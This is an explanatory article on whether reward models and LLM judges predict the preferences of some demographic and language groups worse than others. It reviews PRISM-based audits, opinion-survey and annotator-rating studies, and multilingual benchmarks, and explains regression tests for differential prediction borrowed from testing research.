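# Do reward models and LLM judges predict some groups' preferences worse than others?

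## What does it mean for a reward model to predict one group worse than another?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers fit it to people's choices between responses, then use its scores to train other AI models or to pick the best of several outputs. For an LLM judge, developers skip this fitting and instead prompt a large language model (LLM) to rate or compare responses in place of a human rater. Both are substitutes for human opinion, which is slow and expensive to collect. "Learned reward signal" refers to the output of either.

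People disagree about what makes a response good, so one reward signal can't match everyone's preferences. It may also match some groups of users better than others, for example by age, religion or country. Fidelity is how well the signal predicts the preferences that a person or group actually expresses. Whether fidelity differs between groups is several questions, because researchers have measured different things under the heading of bias or unfairness, and a reward model can do badly on one and fine on another.

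### How people's choices become a score

Preference data come from people who read two or more responses to the same prompt and mark which is better. Most are paid labellers, though products such as ChatGPT sometimes ask ordinary users to choose between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, describes the usual form as a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have five steps, with a tie in the middle. An early Anthropic project used eight, with no option for a tie. Training then keeps only which response won (the "chosen" one) and which lost (the "rejected" one). The chosen response is only the better of those shown, and both may be wrong. Outsiders know little about who the labellers are. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind them.

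The standard way to turn wins and losses into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points 0.88. To fit a reward model, a developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters until the average of

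$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

over all the labelled pairs is as small as possible. A pair in which the chosen response leads by two points adds about 0.13 to the total. If it trails by two points, the pair adds about 2.13.

The formula has no term for who made the choice. Suppose 70 of 100 labellers prefer A and 30 prefer B. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The 30 dissenters only make that lead smaller. If those 30 make up one whole group, the reward model ranks this pair incorrectly for everyone in the group, even though it fits the data perfectly.

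As Lambert points out, only differences between scores count in this formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on using reward models to select across prompts, proves that replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)+c(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, does not change the loss, the accuracy on pairs, or the ranking within each prompt. This is because $c(x)$ cancels in every comparison between two responses to $x$. Bradley–Terry training therefore does not determine whether the answers to one person's question should score higher than the answers to someone else's.

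Once fitted, the reward model steers the training of another model, which researchers call the policy. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, give the usual objective, here for a single prompt:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The training objective is the reward for the responses the policy $\pi$ produces, minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting from its starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward for every response to a prompt $x$ raises this objective by the same amount for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The best policy does depend on the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Where the reward model ranks those responses in the wrong order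 for some group, training moves the policy toward responses that the group likes less.

Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge can work from a prompt alone, without being fitted to preference data, though some developers do train models specially for judging. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, with instructions to act impartially, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the length and order of the two answers, and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. The judge often outputs only a verdict, with no score. A researcher can still count how often the verdict matches a user's choice, but for any analysis that needs numerical predictions, the judge must also give ratings or probabilities.

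### The counterpart in testing

Using a reward model to predict users' preferences is similar to using a college admissions test to predict students' grades. The test score is the predictor, and the student's later grades are the criterion, the outcome the score should predict. For a reward model, the predictor is the reward and the criterion is the user's choice or rating. The groups being compared are groups of users instead of test-takers.

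The parallel is imperfect because a student produces both the score and the grades, whereas the reward is assigned to a response and the user supplies only the choices it is meant to predict. An ordinary reward model has no information about who is reading, so two users from different groups who see the same response to the same prompt face the same reward. Any difference in fidelity between them must then come from their choices. When users write their own prompts, as they do in real life, the rewards differ too, which makes it harder to tell where a gap comes from.

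The problem first arose in testing. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which barred discrimination by employers and by universities with federal funding. Tests for jobs and college places immediately came under public scrutiny, and researchers had to define test bias mathematically. Within a few years, T. Anne Cleary gave the classic definition, under which a test is biased against a group if the regression line common to all groups consistently predicts that group's outcomes too low, and biased in its favor if the line consistently predicts them too high.

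### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The reward model is worse for this group" can mean any of the following:

1. Texts associated with the group get lower scores.
2. The signal agrees less often with the group's choices.
3. The regression line that links score to rating is different in the group.
4. The score measures something else in the group.

Lower scores are the easiest to measure, because researchers don't have to ask the group anything. Song and colleagues took 2,000 scientific paper abstracts from each of eight disciplines and treated the disciplines as occupational groups. They paired each abstract with a prompt asking for an abstract to match the paper's title, then scored the pairs with eight reward models. They defined fairness as equal average reward across groups, assuming that the texts are equally good. All eight models gave average rewards that differed significantly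 across groups, so none met this definition.

That is a real difference in scores, but it is weak evidence about fidelity. Physicists and economists had different prompts, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. The main measure divides the largest gap between two disciplines by the model's mean score, which depends on an arbitrary zero point. The results range from about 10% to 263%, except for one model at −112% because its mean score is negative. The objection is weaker for reward models that developers fit directly to numerical ratings, because such fitting ties each prompt's level to the ratings, as *Poolwise* shows.

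A researcher can avoid the prompt problem by holding the question fixed. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group would, and compared the average rewards of the answers. This makes the groups' rewards easier to compare, but it still involves no choices by actual members of the groups. Researchers who study testing had run into the same limit. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote the psychologist Thorndike, who held that a judgement about fairness has to rest on the inferences people draw from a test, not on a comparison of two groups' mean scores.

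For agreement one needs real users. In a separate part of their study, Li and colleagues turned users' ratings into pairs and counted a pair as a match when the reward model and the user ranked the two responses the same way. A group's agreement rate is its share of matches:

$$\alpha(s) = \frac{\text{pairs on which reward model and user agree}}{\text{all pairs rated by users in group } s}.$$

Their measure of disparity is the gap between the highest and lowest group agreement rates. Testing researchers would call this differential validity, meaning that the predictor tracks the outcome more closely in one group than in another.

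A reward model can give lower scores to the responses one group receives without agreeing less often with that group's preferences. In an invented example, gardeners and anglers each ask a chatbot four questions, and each question gets two responses. The reward model scores everything about fishing three points lower.

| Question | Scores, gardeners | Scores, anglers | Response the user chose (both groups) | Does the reward model agree? |
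|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 3 | 2 and 0 | first | yes |
| 2 | 4 and 6 | 1 and 3 | second | yes |
| 3 | 5 and 4 | 2 and 1 | first | yes |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 0 and 3 | first | no |

The model agrees with both groups on three pairs out of four, and every Bradley–Terry probability is the same for both because the score gap in each pair is the same. But the gardeners' responses average 4.5 and the anglers' 1.5, so the model is very unfair to anglers by the standard of equal average reward. Conversely, if the anglers' responses had the gardeners' scores and the anglers chose the second response to question 3, the averages would be equal, but the model would agree with the anglers on only two pairs out of four.

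A reward model can score one dialect much lower than another without losing much accuracy on it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate a standard set of prompts and responses into African American Language, a variety of English that Black people speak in the United States and Canada, and scored both versions with 17 reward models. RM-Mistral-7B favoured the original texts most, with a standardised difference in scores of 1.03, but its accuracy fell by only two percentage points on the translated pairs, which was not statistically significant. BTRM_Qwen2_7b had a score gap less than half that size (0.49), and its accuracy fell by seven points. The labels for which response was better came from the original dataset, so these accuracies don't show how well the models predict what speakers of African American Language would have chosen.

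Lower scores can still do harm. If two responses to the same prompt differ mainly in dialect and the one in African American Language scores lower, training on those scores moves the policy away from that dialect. This gap doesn't cancel as the anglers' three points do, because it affects only one of the two responses.

Some studies compare a model's distribution of opinions with a group's. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, converted rewards for the possible answers to a survey question into probabilities and checked how close these were to the share of a group that gave each answer. This is a reasonable measure of whose opinions a model resembles, but it doesn't measure agreement with individuals. A reward model that gives yes and no equal probability perfectly matches a group that splits evenly, but it doesn't help predict any one member's answer.

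An agreement rate also ignores how strong a preference is. It records only which response won, so a user who barely prefers A counts the same as one who finds B unbearable. The regression line can show differences that the agreement rate misses. Suppose one extra point of reward goes with ten more points on a 100-point rating among gardeners but only four more among anglers. The reward model may order the responses equally well for both groups and still exaggerate how much the difference between responses matters to anglers. Alternatively, the two groups' lines may be parallel, with anglers' ratings eight points lower at every level of reward, so that a single line fitted to both groups overpredicts anglers' ratings. Testing researchers call either pattern differential prediction.

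The claim that the score measures something else is more basic, because the other comparisons assume that the score measures the same thing for every group. For example, a reward model's scores might follow the quality of the advice when the text is in standard English, but partly follow grammar when it is in a dialect, so the same score would mean different things. Human ratings can have the same problem. Two people may think equally well of an answer, but one gives it 95 while the other, who avoids the ends of any scale, gives it 80. Measurement invariance requires that people with the same underlying opinion have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. Where it fails, a gap between groups in averages or regression lines may reflect how the scores were measured more than people's preferences.

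### The PRISM dataset

Comparing groups of users requires data on both their preferences and who they are, and most preference datasets lack the latter. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected in November and December 2023 and describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific. Each person filled in a survey on age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency and country, and on what they wanted from an AI system. Of these people, 1,396 then had a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 LLMs.

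Participants wrote their own prompts. The instructions asked for a mix of free conversation, topics close to the participant's values, and topics on which people in their community or country disagree. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which gave two responses at every later turn. This produced 68,371 ratings. An opening turn with four answers yields six pairs. A later turn yields one pair, and the choice is usually closer because both responses come from the same model.

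Some features of the design make it harder to compare groups. Participants chose their own prompts, so groups differ in what they asked about. Older participants, for instance, talked more about elections and travel than younger ones. Kirk and colleagues also warn that slider ratings are less comparable from person to person than rankings are. The sample includes groups of about 300 people each from the United States and Britain, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but overall it leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. The models were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings, which makes the responses much shorter than what chatbots normally produce. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants, about a third of the original sample, to judge four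 more models.

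## Whose preferences do current reward models and LLM judges predict worst?

The audit by Li and colleagues is the most direct evidence, because it compares reward models with choices that PRISM users made. Other researchers have compared models with survey answers, with people's ratings of how offensive or polite a text is, and with preference labels carried over from English into other languages. The results roughly agree on race and ethnicity, conflict on education, and show little difference by gender.

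### Reward models and the choices of PRISM users

Li and colleagues scored the PRISM responses with nine openly available reward models, ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each of nine attributes, they computed every group's agreement rate and the agreement disparity, which is the gap between the highest and lowest rates. If a model's highest agreement rate for any age group is 66% and its lowest is 61%, its disparity on age is five points. They also ran a chi-squared test, which gives the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the groups did not really differ.

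The table shows the range of gaps across the nine models, how many of them had a significant result at the 5% level, and the size of the smallest group in each comparison.

| Attribute | Gap between best and worst group (points) | Models with a significant result | Users in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 | 20 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 | 95 |
| Employment status | 1.3–5.3 | 8 of 9 | 43 |
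| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 7 of 9 | 21 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 | 3 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 | 43 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 | 5 |
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 | 3 |

Religion has the widest gaps, but PRISM includes only three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions, and groups this small can have agreement rates far from the average by chance alone. The location gaps are smaller but more reliable, since every region in the comparison has at least 43 users. RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B is the exception on religion, location and employment status, and it has the widest ethnicity gap of the nine models.

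An eight-point gap is large for this dataset. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, reports 64% accuracy on PRISM pairs for a 7-billion-parameter reward model fitted to PRISM and tested on users outside its training data. Guessing would give 50%, so eight points is more than half of what such a model gains over guessing. It is also well above the roughly three points separating this model from a similar one with half a billion parameters.

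Li and colleagues identify the groups with the highest and lowest agreement only on a chart of deviations from the average. Their tables show that agreement varies with religion, ethnicity and location, but don't rank the groups. The study also reports whose wishes for an AI system differed most from everyone else's in PRISM's opening survey: people under 24 or over 55, the unemployed and retired, followers of folk religions, Black participants and people living in Africa. Agreement may be lower for groups with unusual preferences, but the survey doesn't measure it.

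The study also compares groups using simulated answers to controversial questions. Among the religious categories, answers in the role of a non-religious person earned the highest average reward (−6.33) and answers in the role of a Buddhist the lowest (−7.23). Among regions, the United States scored highest (−5.30) and Latin America and the Caribbean lowest (−6.10). The regional pattern held only in part when Li and colleagues checked it on CIVICS, a collection of public statements about civic values, though they report that it held. European texts scored well, but Canadian texts came second to last among seven countries, whereas North America outside the US had ranked second highest in the simulation.

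The choice of preference data seems to matter a lot. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b start from the same language model, but RM-Mistral-7B has larger gaps for location (8.1 points versus 5.1) and religion (14.9 versus 9.9). Li and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to be fairer, but caution that the models' training data also differ. The evidence for this is thin, since the largest of their nine models has the smallest age gap (1.0) but also the largest religion gap (16.1).

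### Reward models and opinion surveys

Elle compared reward models with people's survey answers. The main dataset, OpinionQA, comes from Pew Research Center surveys in the United States and has 493 multiple-choice questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Elle scored every answer to every question with seven open reward models, mostly in the third quarter of 2024, so all seven are old by now. Elle then converted the scores for each question into probabilities with the softmax function, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options.

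To compare these with a group's answers, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, wherever the answers had a natural order. It is the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel. The alignment score for a group is

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W\big(D_M(q),\,D_G(q)\big)}{N-1}\right),$$

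where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_M$ the reward model's distribution, $D_G$ the group's distribution, $W$ the distance between them, and $N$ the number of possible answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0 means that the two distributions sit at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose 50% of a group think the government does too little about a problem, 30% think it does the right amount and 20% think it does too much, while the reward model's probabilities for those answers are 20%, 30% and 50%. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 30% of the weight by two steps, a distance of 0.6. The largest possible distance with three answers is 2, so the score is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7.

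The score depended mainly on the reward model. On PRISM, where the answers have no natural order and Elle used a different distance measure, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the groups ranked in mostly the same order whichever model was used. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. The best-matched people came from the American South and had less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 and people who gave their party as "Other" also ranked well, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked badly.

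The order of groups was very similar across models for income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.8). It was much less similar for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.3), and hardly similar at all for citizenship (0.05). The finding about education is therefore less certain than the one about income.

The measure may explain part of the ranking. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, its probabilities are nearly even, which matches a divided group better than a group whose members answer alike. People at the political extremes probably answer more alike than most. They would then rank low even if the reward model had no leaning on the question. The same would happen with every model whose probabilities are nearly even, which would make the models' rankings look consistent.

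Even a reward model that matched survey opinions perfectly might predict people's choices between responses poorly. A survey answer is a few words long, while a chatbot's response also has a tone, length and level of detail, and may contain mistakes. Someone who strongly favours gun control may still prefer a balanced answer to one that simply agrees with them. Most of what people ask a chatbot also has no counterpart in a Pew survey. Elle's results are best read as evidence about which opinions the models reward when two answers differ only in opinion.

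Elle also ran the models on BBQ and StereoSet, two sets of test questions about stereotypes. Their results were less alike on these tests. UltraRM preferred stereotyped sentences for every demographic group in StereoSet, while most of the others preferred stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences about equally often. On BBQ, all seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women.

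### LLM judges and the ratings of different groups

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used 23 open language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters as judges. For eleven models, they had both a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. The judges rated 7,210 English texts on five-point scales, scoring tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness. The same texts had 43,402 ratings from 971 people who had reported their gender, age, race and education.

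Occhipinti and colleagues take the probability a model gives to each of the five ratings and compare these probabilities with the distribution of ratings in each group. They use the same score as Elle does for ordered survey answers. They compare distributions because averages can hide disagreement. For one Reddit comment, four men chose the second and third points of the scale and four women split between the two ends and the middle, but both groups had the same average.

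With no information about the annotator, all the base models and most of the instruct models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruct models. On a five-point scale, 0.089 is equivalent to moving more than a third of the probability one step further from Black annotators' ratings. Every model matched college-educated annotators best, ahead of both those with a high-school education or less and those with a graduate degree. The average gap by gender was below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruct models were closest to the youngest.

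The spread of a distribution can distort this score too, and groups with fewer annotators per text have lumpier distributions that are harder to match. To check for this, Occhipinti and colleagues compared groups with equal numbers of annotators. The race gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruct models and most of the base models, so the direction of the gap is better established than its size. They also mention that Schäfer and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in two proprietary models, with Black annotators furthest from the judge and no effect of gender.

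Participants in the study rated single texts rather than choosing between two chatbot responses. A judge that mispredicts what Black readers find offensive will probably also mispredict their choice when one of two responses is offensive. The study gives no reason to expect a gap on questions about tax forms or Python code.

Newer models can still fail for a single group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) introduces a statistical test of whether an LLM can stand in for human annotators and applies it to DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Four models passed when compared with all annotators together: GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini-3.1-Pro and the older Gemma-3-12B. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed in each of 13 demographic groups, while the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

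### Telling the judge who the annotator is

If an LLM judge's default ratings are closer to some groups' ratings than to others', an obvious remedy is sociodemographic prompting, which means naming a group in the prompt and asking the judge to answer as a member of it. Occhipinti and colleagues added profiles with one attribute, such as "Black", or two, such as "Black" and "woman", and measured whether the judge's ratings moved closer to those of real members of that group.

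Profiles improved ten of the eleven base models, and their average effect on base models was positive for every group. For the twelve instruct models, the kind people use as judges, the average effect was close to zero: five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. The effect on instruct models also differed by group. Profiles brought them slightly closer to White annotators and to men, but took them further from Black annotators (−0.033), Asian annotators and women. The largest drops were on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women.

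This seems to happen because the profile triggers a stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the Black profile raised the instruct models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated comments almost exactly like everyone else (+0.003), but their profile raised the ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators found emails less polite than average (−0.027), but their profile raised the politeness ratings by 0.029.

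Most profiles raised the judges' ratings, whichever group they named. This brought the ratings closer to people's on politeness, because the judges had started too low (an average of 0.38, against 0.58 for people), but it made the match worse on offensiveness. The correlation between how much a profile raised the ratings and how much the match improved was 0.75 for politeness and −0.93 for offensiveness. Demographic prompting can therefore improve a score by correcting an error that affects everyone, without capturing how the named group differs from others.

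Larger models matched annotators better overall, but they gained no more from the profiles than small ones did (a correlation of 0.016 between the logarithm of model size and the gain).

In an earlier, similar test of reward models, Elle placed a demographic description before each survey question, in one of three formats. The effects were small, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the description.

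### Accuracy by users' language

Most multilingual benchmarks are made by translating English response pairs in which the better response is already labeled. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) ran four reward models and four LLM judges on RewardBench, a standard English benchmark of such pairs, and on M-RewardBench, its translation into 22 other languages.

All four reward models were most accurate in English, sometimes tied with another language, on both ordinary chat and safety prompts. The drop in accuracy from English to the worst language varied a lot.

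| Reward model | Chat: English | Chat: lowest | Safety: English | Safety: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 97% | 56% (Hebrew) | 90% | 75% (Hebrew) |
| Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 99% | 74% (Hebrew) | 93% | 79% (Arabic) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 70% (Japanese) | 93% | 77% (Ukrainian) |
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | 98% | 90% (Chinese) | 92% | 80% (Greek, Hindi, Persian) |

Accuracy is high for many languages, but Zhou and colleagues overstate this when they call it uniformly high. One reward model got only 56% of Hebrew chat pairs right, when guessing would get about 50%. The LLM judges varied less across languages. Qwen 2.5 72B's chat accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Hebrew, and two of the four judges did slightly better in Italian than in English.

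Languages that received higher scores were not judged more accurately. Reward models and LLM judges both scored the same content higher in languages with less text on the web. Among reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81. In several reward models, Hebrew and Hindi were near the bottom for accuracy but near the top for average score. These score differences matter when developers use one cut-off for every language. Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly, but only 23% of English responses passed the common cut-off, compared with 67% of Ukrainian ones.

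These models are at least a generation behind current ones. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, reports that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and a newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, beat the original results on M-RewardBench. But *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that the benchmark includes no low-resource languages, which have little digital text and are where one would expect the worst predictions. That paper adds Bengali and Kazakh for judges of combined images and text.

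Translated pairs are also a limited test of how well a model predicts the preferences of people who speak the target language, because the labels come from the English originals. A correct answer in Hebrew, for example, means the model picked the response someone preferred in English. Hebrew speakers might have chosen differently, particularly where a translation reads awkwardly.

For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues collected preferences directly in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Annotators with native or near-native proficiency compared 2,205 pairs of responses, choosing A, B or a tie on overall quality and four narrower criteria. Twelve LLM judges then did the same. The main measure is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each verdict and averages the results, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Judges agreed with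 people most in Hindi, where the median judge scored 56.2. In the other six languages, including English, the median was between 35.4 and 44.5.

The results don't show that LLM judges understand Hindi speakers best, because agreement also depends on how often annotators call ties. The annotators called a tie on overall quality for 2% of Hindi pairs and 33.5% of Urdu pairs, and the judges chose ties far less often than people did. Always picking a winner lowers a judge's agreement with annotators only slightly in Hindi but substantially in Urdu. Mikhailov and colleagues also caution that the English part has more varied tasks and responses from older models, and that only one annotator labelled each pair before review. The data outside English is also limited, with between 86 and 200 pairs per language.

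A smaller check in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found almost no gap between languages. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs. Their agreement with the LLM judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.657 for English, 0.627 for Korean and 0.646 for Chinese. One person per language is too few to rule out a modest gap, and Korean and Chinese both have plenty of text online, so the result may not hold for languages with less.

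LLM judges agree less with people in several Indian languages. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an evaluation in which people and an LLM judge had an average kappa of 0.49 when comparing pairs of responses, with very low agreement in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. When they rated single responses, the average kappa was 0.31, and agreement was especially low in Bengali and Odia.

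Low agreement with human ratings may simply mean that people also disagree with each other. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) could check this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* because three people had rated each of their 1,182 responses to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On how natural the language sounded, the average correlation was 0.357 between two people and 0.207 between a person and one of five LLM judges, or 58% of the human level. The judges reached 66% of the human level on whether a response contained made-up content, and 88% on whether it met the stated requirements of the task, which is easier to verify. Human disagreement therefore doesn't fully explain the judges' shortfall on the first two measures. But the study has no English comparison, so it can't show that the judges agree less with speakers of Indian languages than with anyone else.

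Another widely cited result instead measures how consistently a judge evaluates the same content in different languages. Fu and Liu (2025) found an average kappa of about 0.3 across 25 languages, and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) notes that kappa was lower for low-resource languages, even when developers had trained the judge for multilingual use. If speakers of all the languages share the same preferences, an inconsistent judge must be wrong in at least some languages, but kappa doesn't show which ones.

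### Where the studies conflict

The studies conflict most clearly on education. Elle's reward models matched people with less formal education best, while all 23 judges in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues matched college graduates best. The two studies used different models and different tasks, and either difference could explain the conflict. The result from Occhipinti and colleagues deserves more weight because they controlled for the spread of the distributions, which could have produced part of Elle's ranking. But when Li and colleagues tested real choices between responses, education made a significant difference for only two of nine models. So far, there is little reason to think that reward models predict the choices of less educated users worse.

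The studies agree more on race and ethnicity. Ethnicity is the only attribute on which all nine of Li and colleagues' models differed significantly between groups, and the study of LLM judges found that they predicted White annotators' preferences better than those of Black and Asian annotators. The failure among Latinx annotators in *AltRA-Test* doesn't contradict this, since Occhipinti and colleagues had too few Latino annotators to include them. However, the order of ethnic groups differed between Elle's reward models. The order may well depend on the model and the kind of text.

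Li and colleagues found significant gaps between age groups in eight models, and the groups ranked in much the same order in Elle's models. Among LLM judges, instruction training seems to reverse the order, from the oldest annotators to the youngest. So a result for one type of model may not hold for another.

The largest gap in this evidence is the 41 points between English and Hebrew for URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, but it comes from translated labels. Where people judged responses in their own language, English had no clear lead in *PRIMEAPE*, and Korean and Chinese were level with English in *Who Pays More for Safety?*. The best sign of a real language gap is the low agreement for LLM judges in Bengali, Marathi and Odia. For reward models, the evidence on languages other than English still consists mostly of translated English preferences.

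## How do slope and intercept tests work, and how do they apply to reward models?

An agreement rate treats a reward lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 5 points. Regression also uses the size of the reward, so it can detect slope and intercept differences that an agreement rate misses.

### Cleary's definition

*Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966; journal version 1968) defines a test as biased if it consistently overpredicts or underpredicts a group's outcomes on the criterion it was designed to predict. Cleary compared the SAT scores and college grades of Black and white students at three colleges. The two groups' regression lines differed at one college, where the common line for both groups overpredicted Black students' grades.

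Because of the word "consistently", a weak test that mispredicts most individuals is still unbiased in this sense if the errors in each group average zero at every score.

People's choices are a reasonable criterion for reward models, because developers fit the models to those choices. They are a less clear-cut criterion for LLM judges, because developers often instruct judges to ignore things that users care about, such as length. If a group of users likes long answers, a judge told to ignore length will mispredict their choices because it is following that instruction.

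### The regression and its coefficients

To apply the definition, an analyst fits one equation to everyone. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, write it as

$$Y = b_0 + b_1X + b_2G + b_3XG + e,$$

where $Y$ is the criterion, $X$ the test score and $e$ the error. $G$ is 0 for members of one group, known as the reference group, and 1 for members of the other, the focal group. Statisticians call this a moderated regression, because membership of a group can change (moderate) the relationship between score and outcome.

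Suppose an analyst regresses gardeners' and anglers' ratings of chatbot responses on the reward $r$, with gardeners as the reference group, and gets

$$\text{rating} = 50 + 10\,r - 8\,G - 6\,rG.$$

The last two terms are zero for gardeners, so their line is $50 + 10r$. The line for anglers is $42 + 4r$. So $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the gardeners' intercept and slope, $b_2$ is the anglers' intercept minus the gardeners' (−8), and $b_3$ is the anglers' slope minus the gardeners' (−6). If $b_2$ and $b_3$ were both zero, the two groups would have the same line and there would be no differential prediction.

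When the slopes differ, $b_2$ is easy to misread because it is the gap between the groups at a reward of exactly zero, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 3 to every reward in the example changes nothing about the responses or the users, but the gardeners' line becomes $20 + 10r$ and the anglers' $30 + 4r$, so $b_2$ goes from −8 to +10. Aguinis and Culpepper (2024), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, describe this coefficient as the average effect of group membership across the range of scores, which is true only if the analyst first subtracts the mean from the scores. Reporting the gap between the lines at a low, a medium and a high reward is safer.

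Comparing lines two at a time is unwieldy when there are many groups. Aguinis and Culpepper quote an alternative from the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the US testing profession's joint guidelines. The analyst fits a single line to everyone and checks whether each group's outcomes deviate systematically from it. This would suit a dataset such as PRISM, which covers many regions and religions.

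### The order of the tests

Sampling error alone will make the coefficients differ a little from zero, so the analyst has to test them. The usual sequence compares three regressions: one with the score only, one that adds the group, and one that also adds the product of score and group. In an invented example with 500 people who each rate one response, they might explain these shares of the variance in ratings:

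| Predictors | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Reward | 0.200 |
| Reward, group | 0.215 |
| Reward, group, reward × group | 0.218 |

For any two of these, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(R^2_{\text{larger}} - R^2_{\text{smaller}})/m}{(1-R^2_{\text{larger}})/(n-k-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of added terms, $k$ the number of predictors in the larger regression and $n$ the number of people.

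The step-down procedure, which Lautenschlager and Mendoza proposed in 1986, begins with the largest regression and works down:

1. Compare the full regression with the reward-only one. This tests slopes and intercepts together. Here $F$ is 5.7, and anything above about 3.0 is significant at the 5% level, so the groups' lines differ somehow.
2. Compare the full regression with the one that leaves out the product term. This tests the slopes. Here $F$ is 1.9 and would have to exceed about 3.9, so there is no clear evidence of different slopes.
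3. Compare the regression on reward and group with the reward-only one. This tests the intercepts on the assumption that the slopes are equal. Here $F$ is 9.5, so the lines are roughly parallel, but one is higher.

Aguinis and colleagues note that if the slopes differ in step 2, some analysts stop there because they have already found differential prediction. Others then test the intercepts while keeping the product term in the regression.

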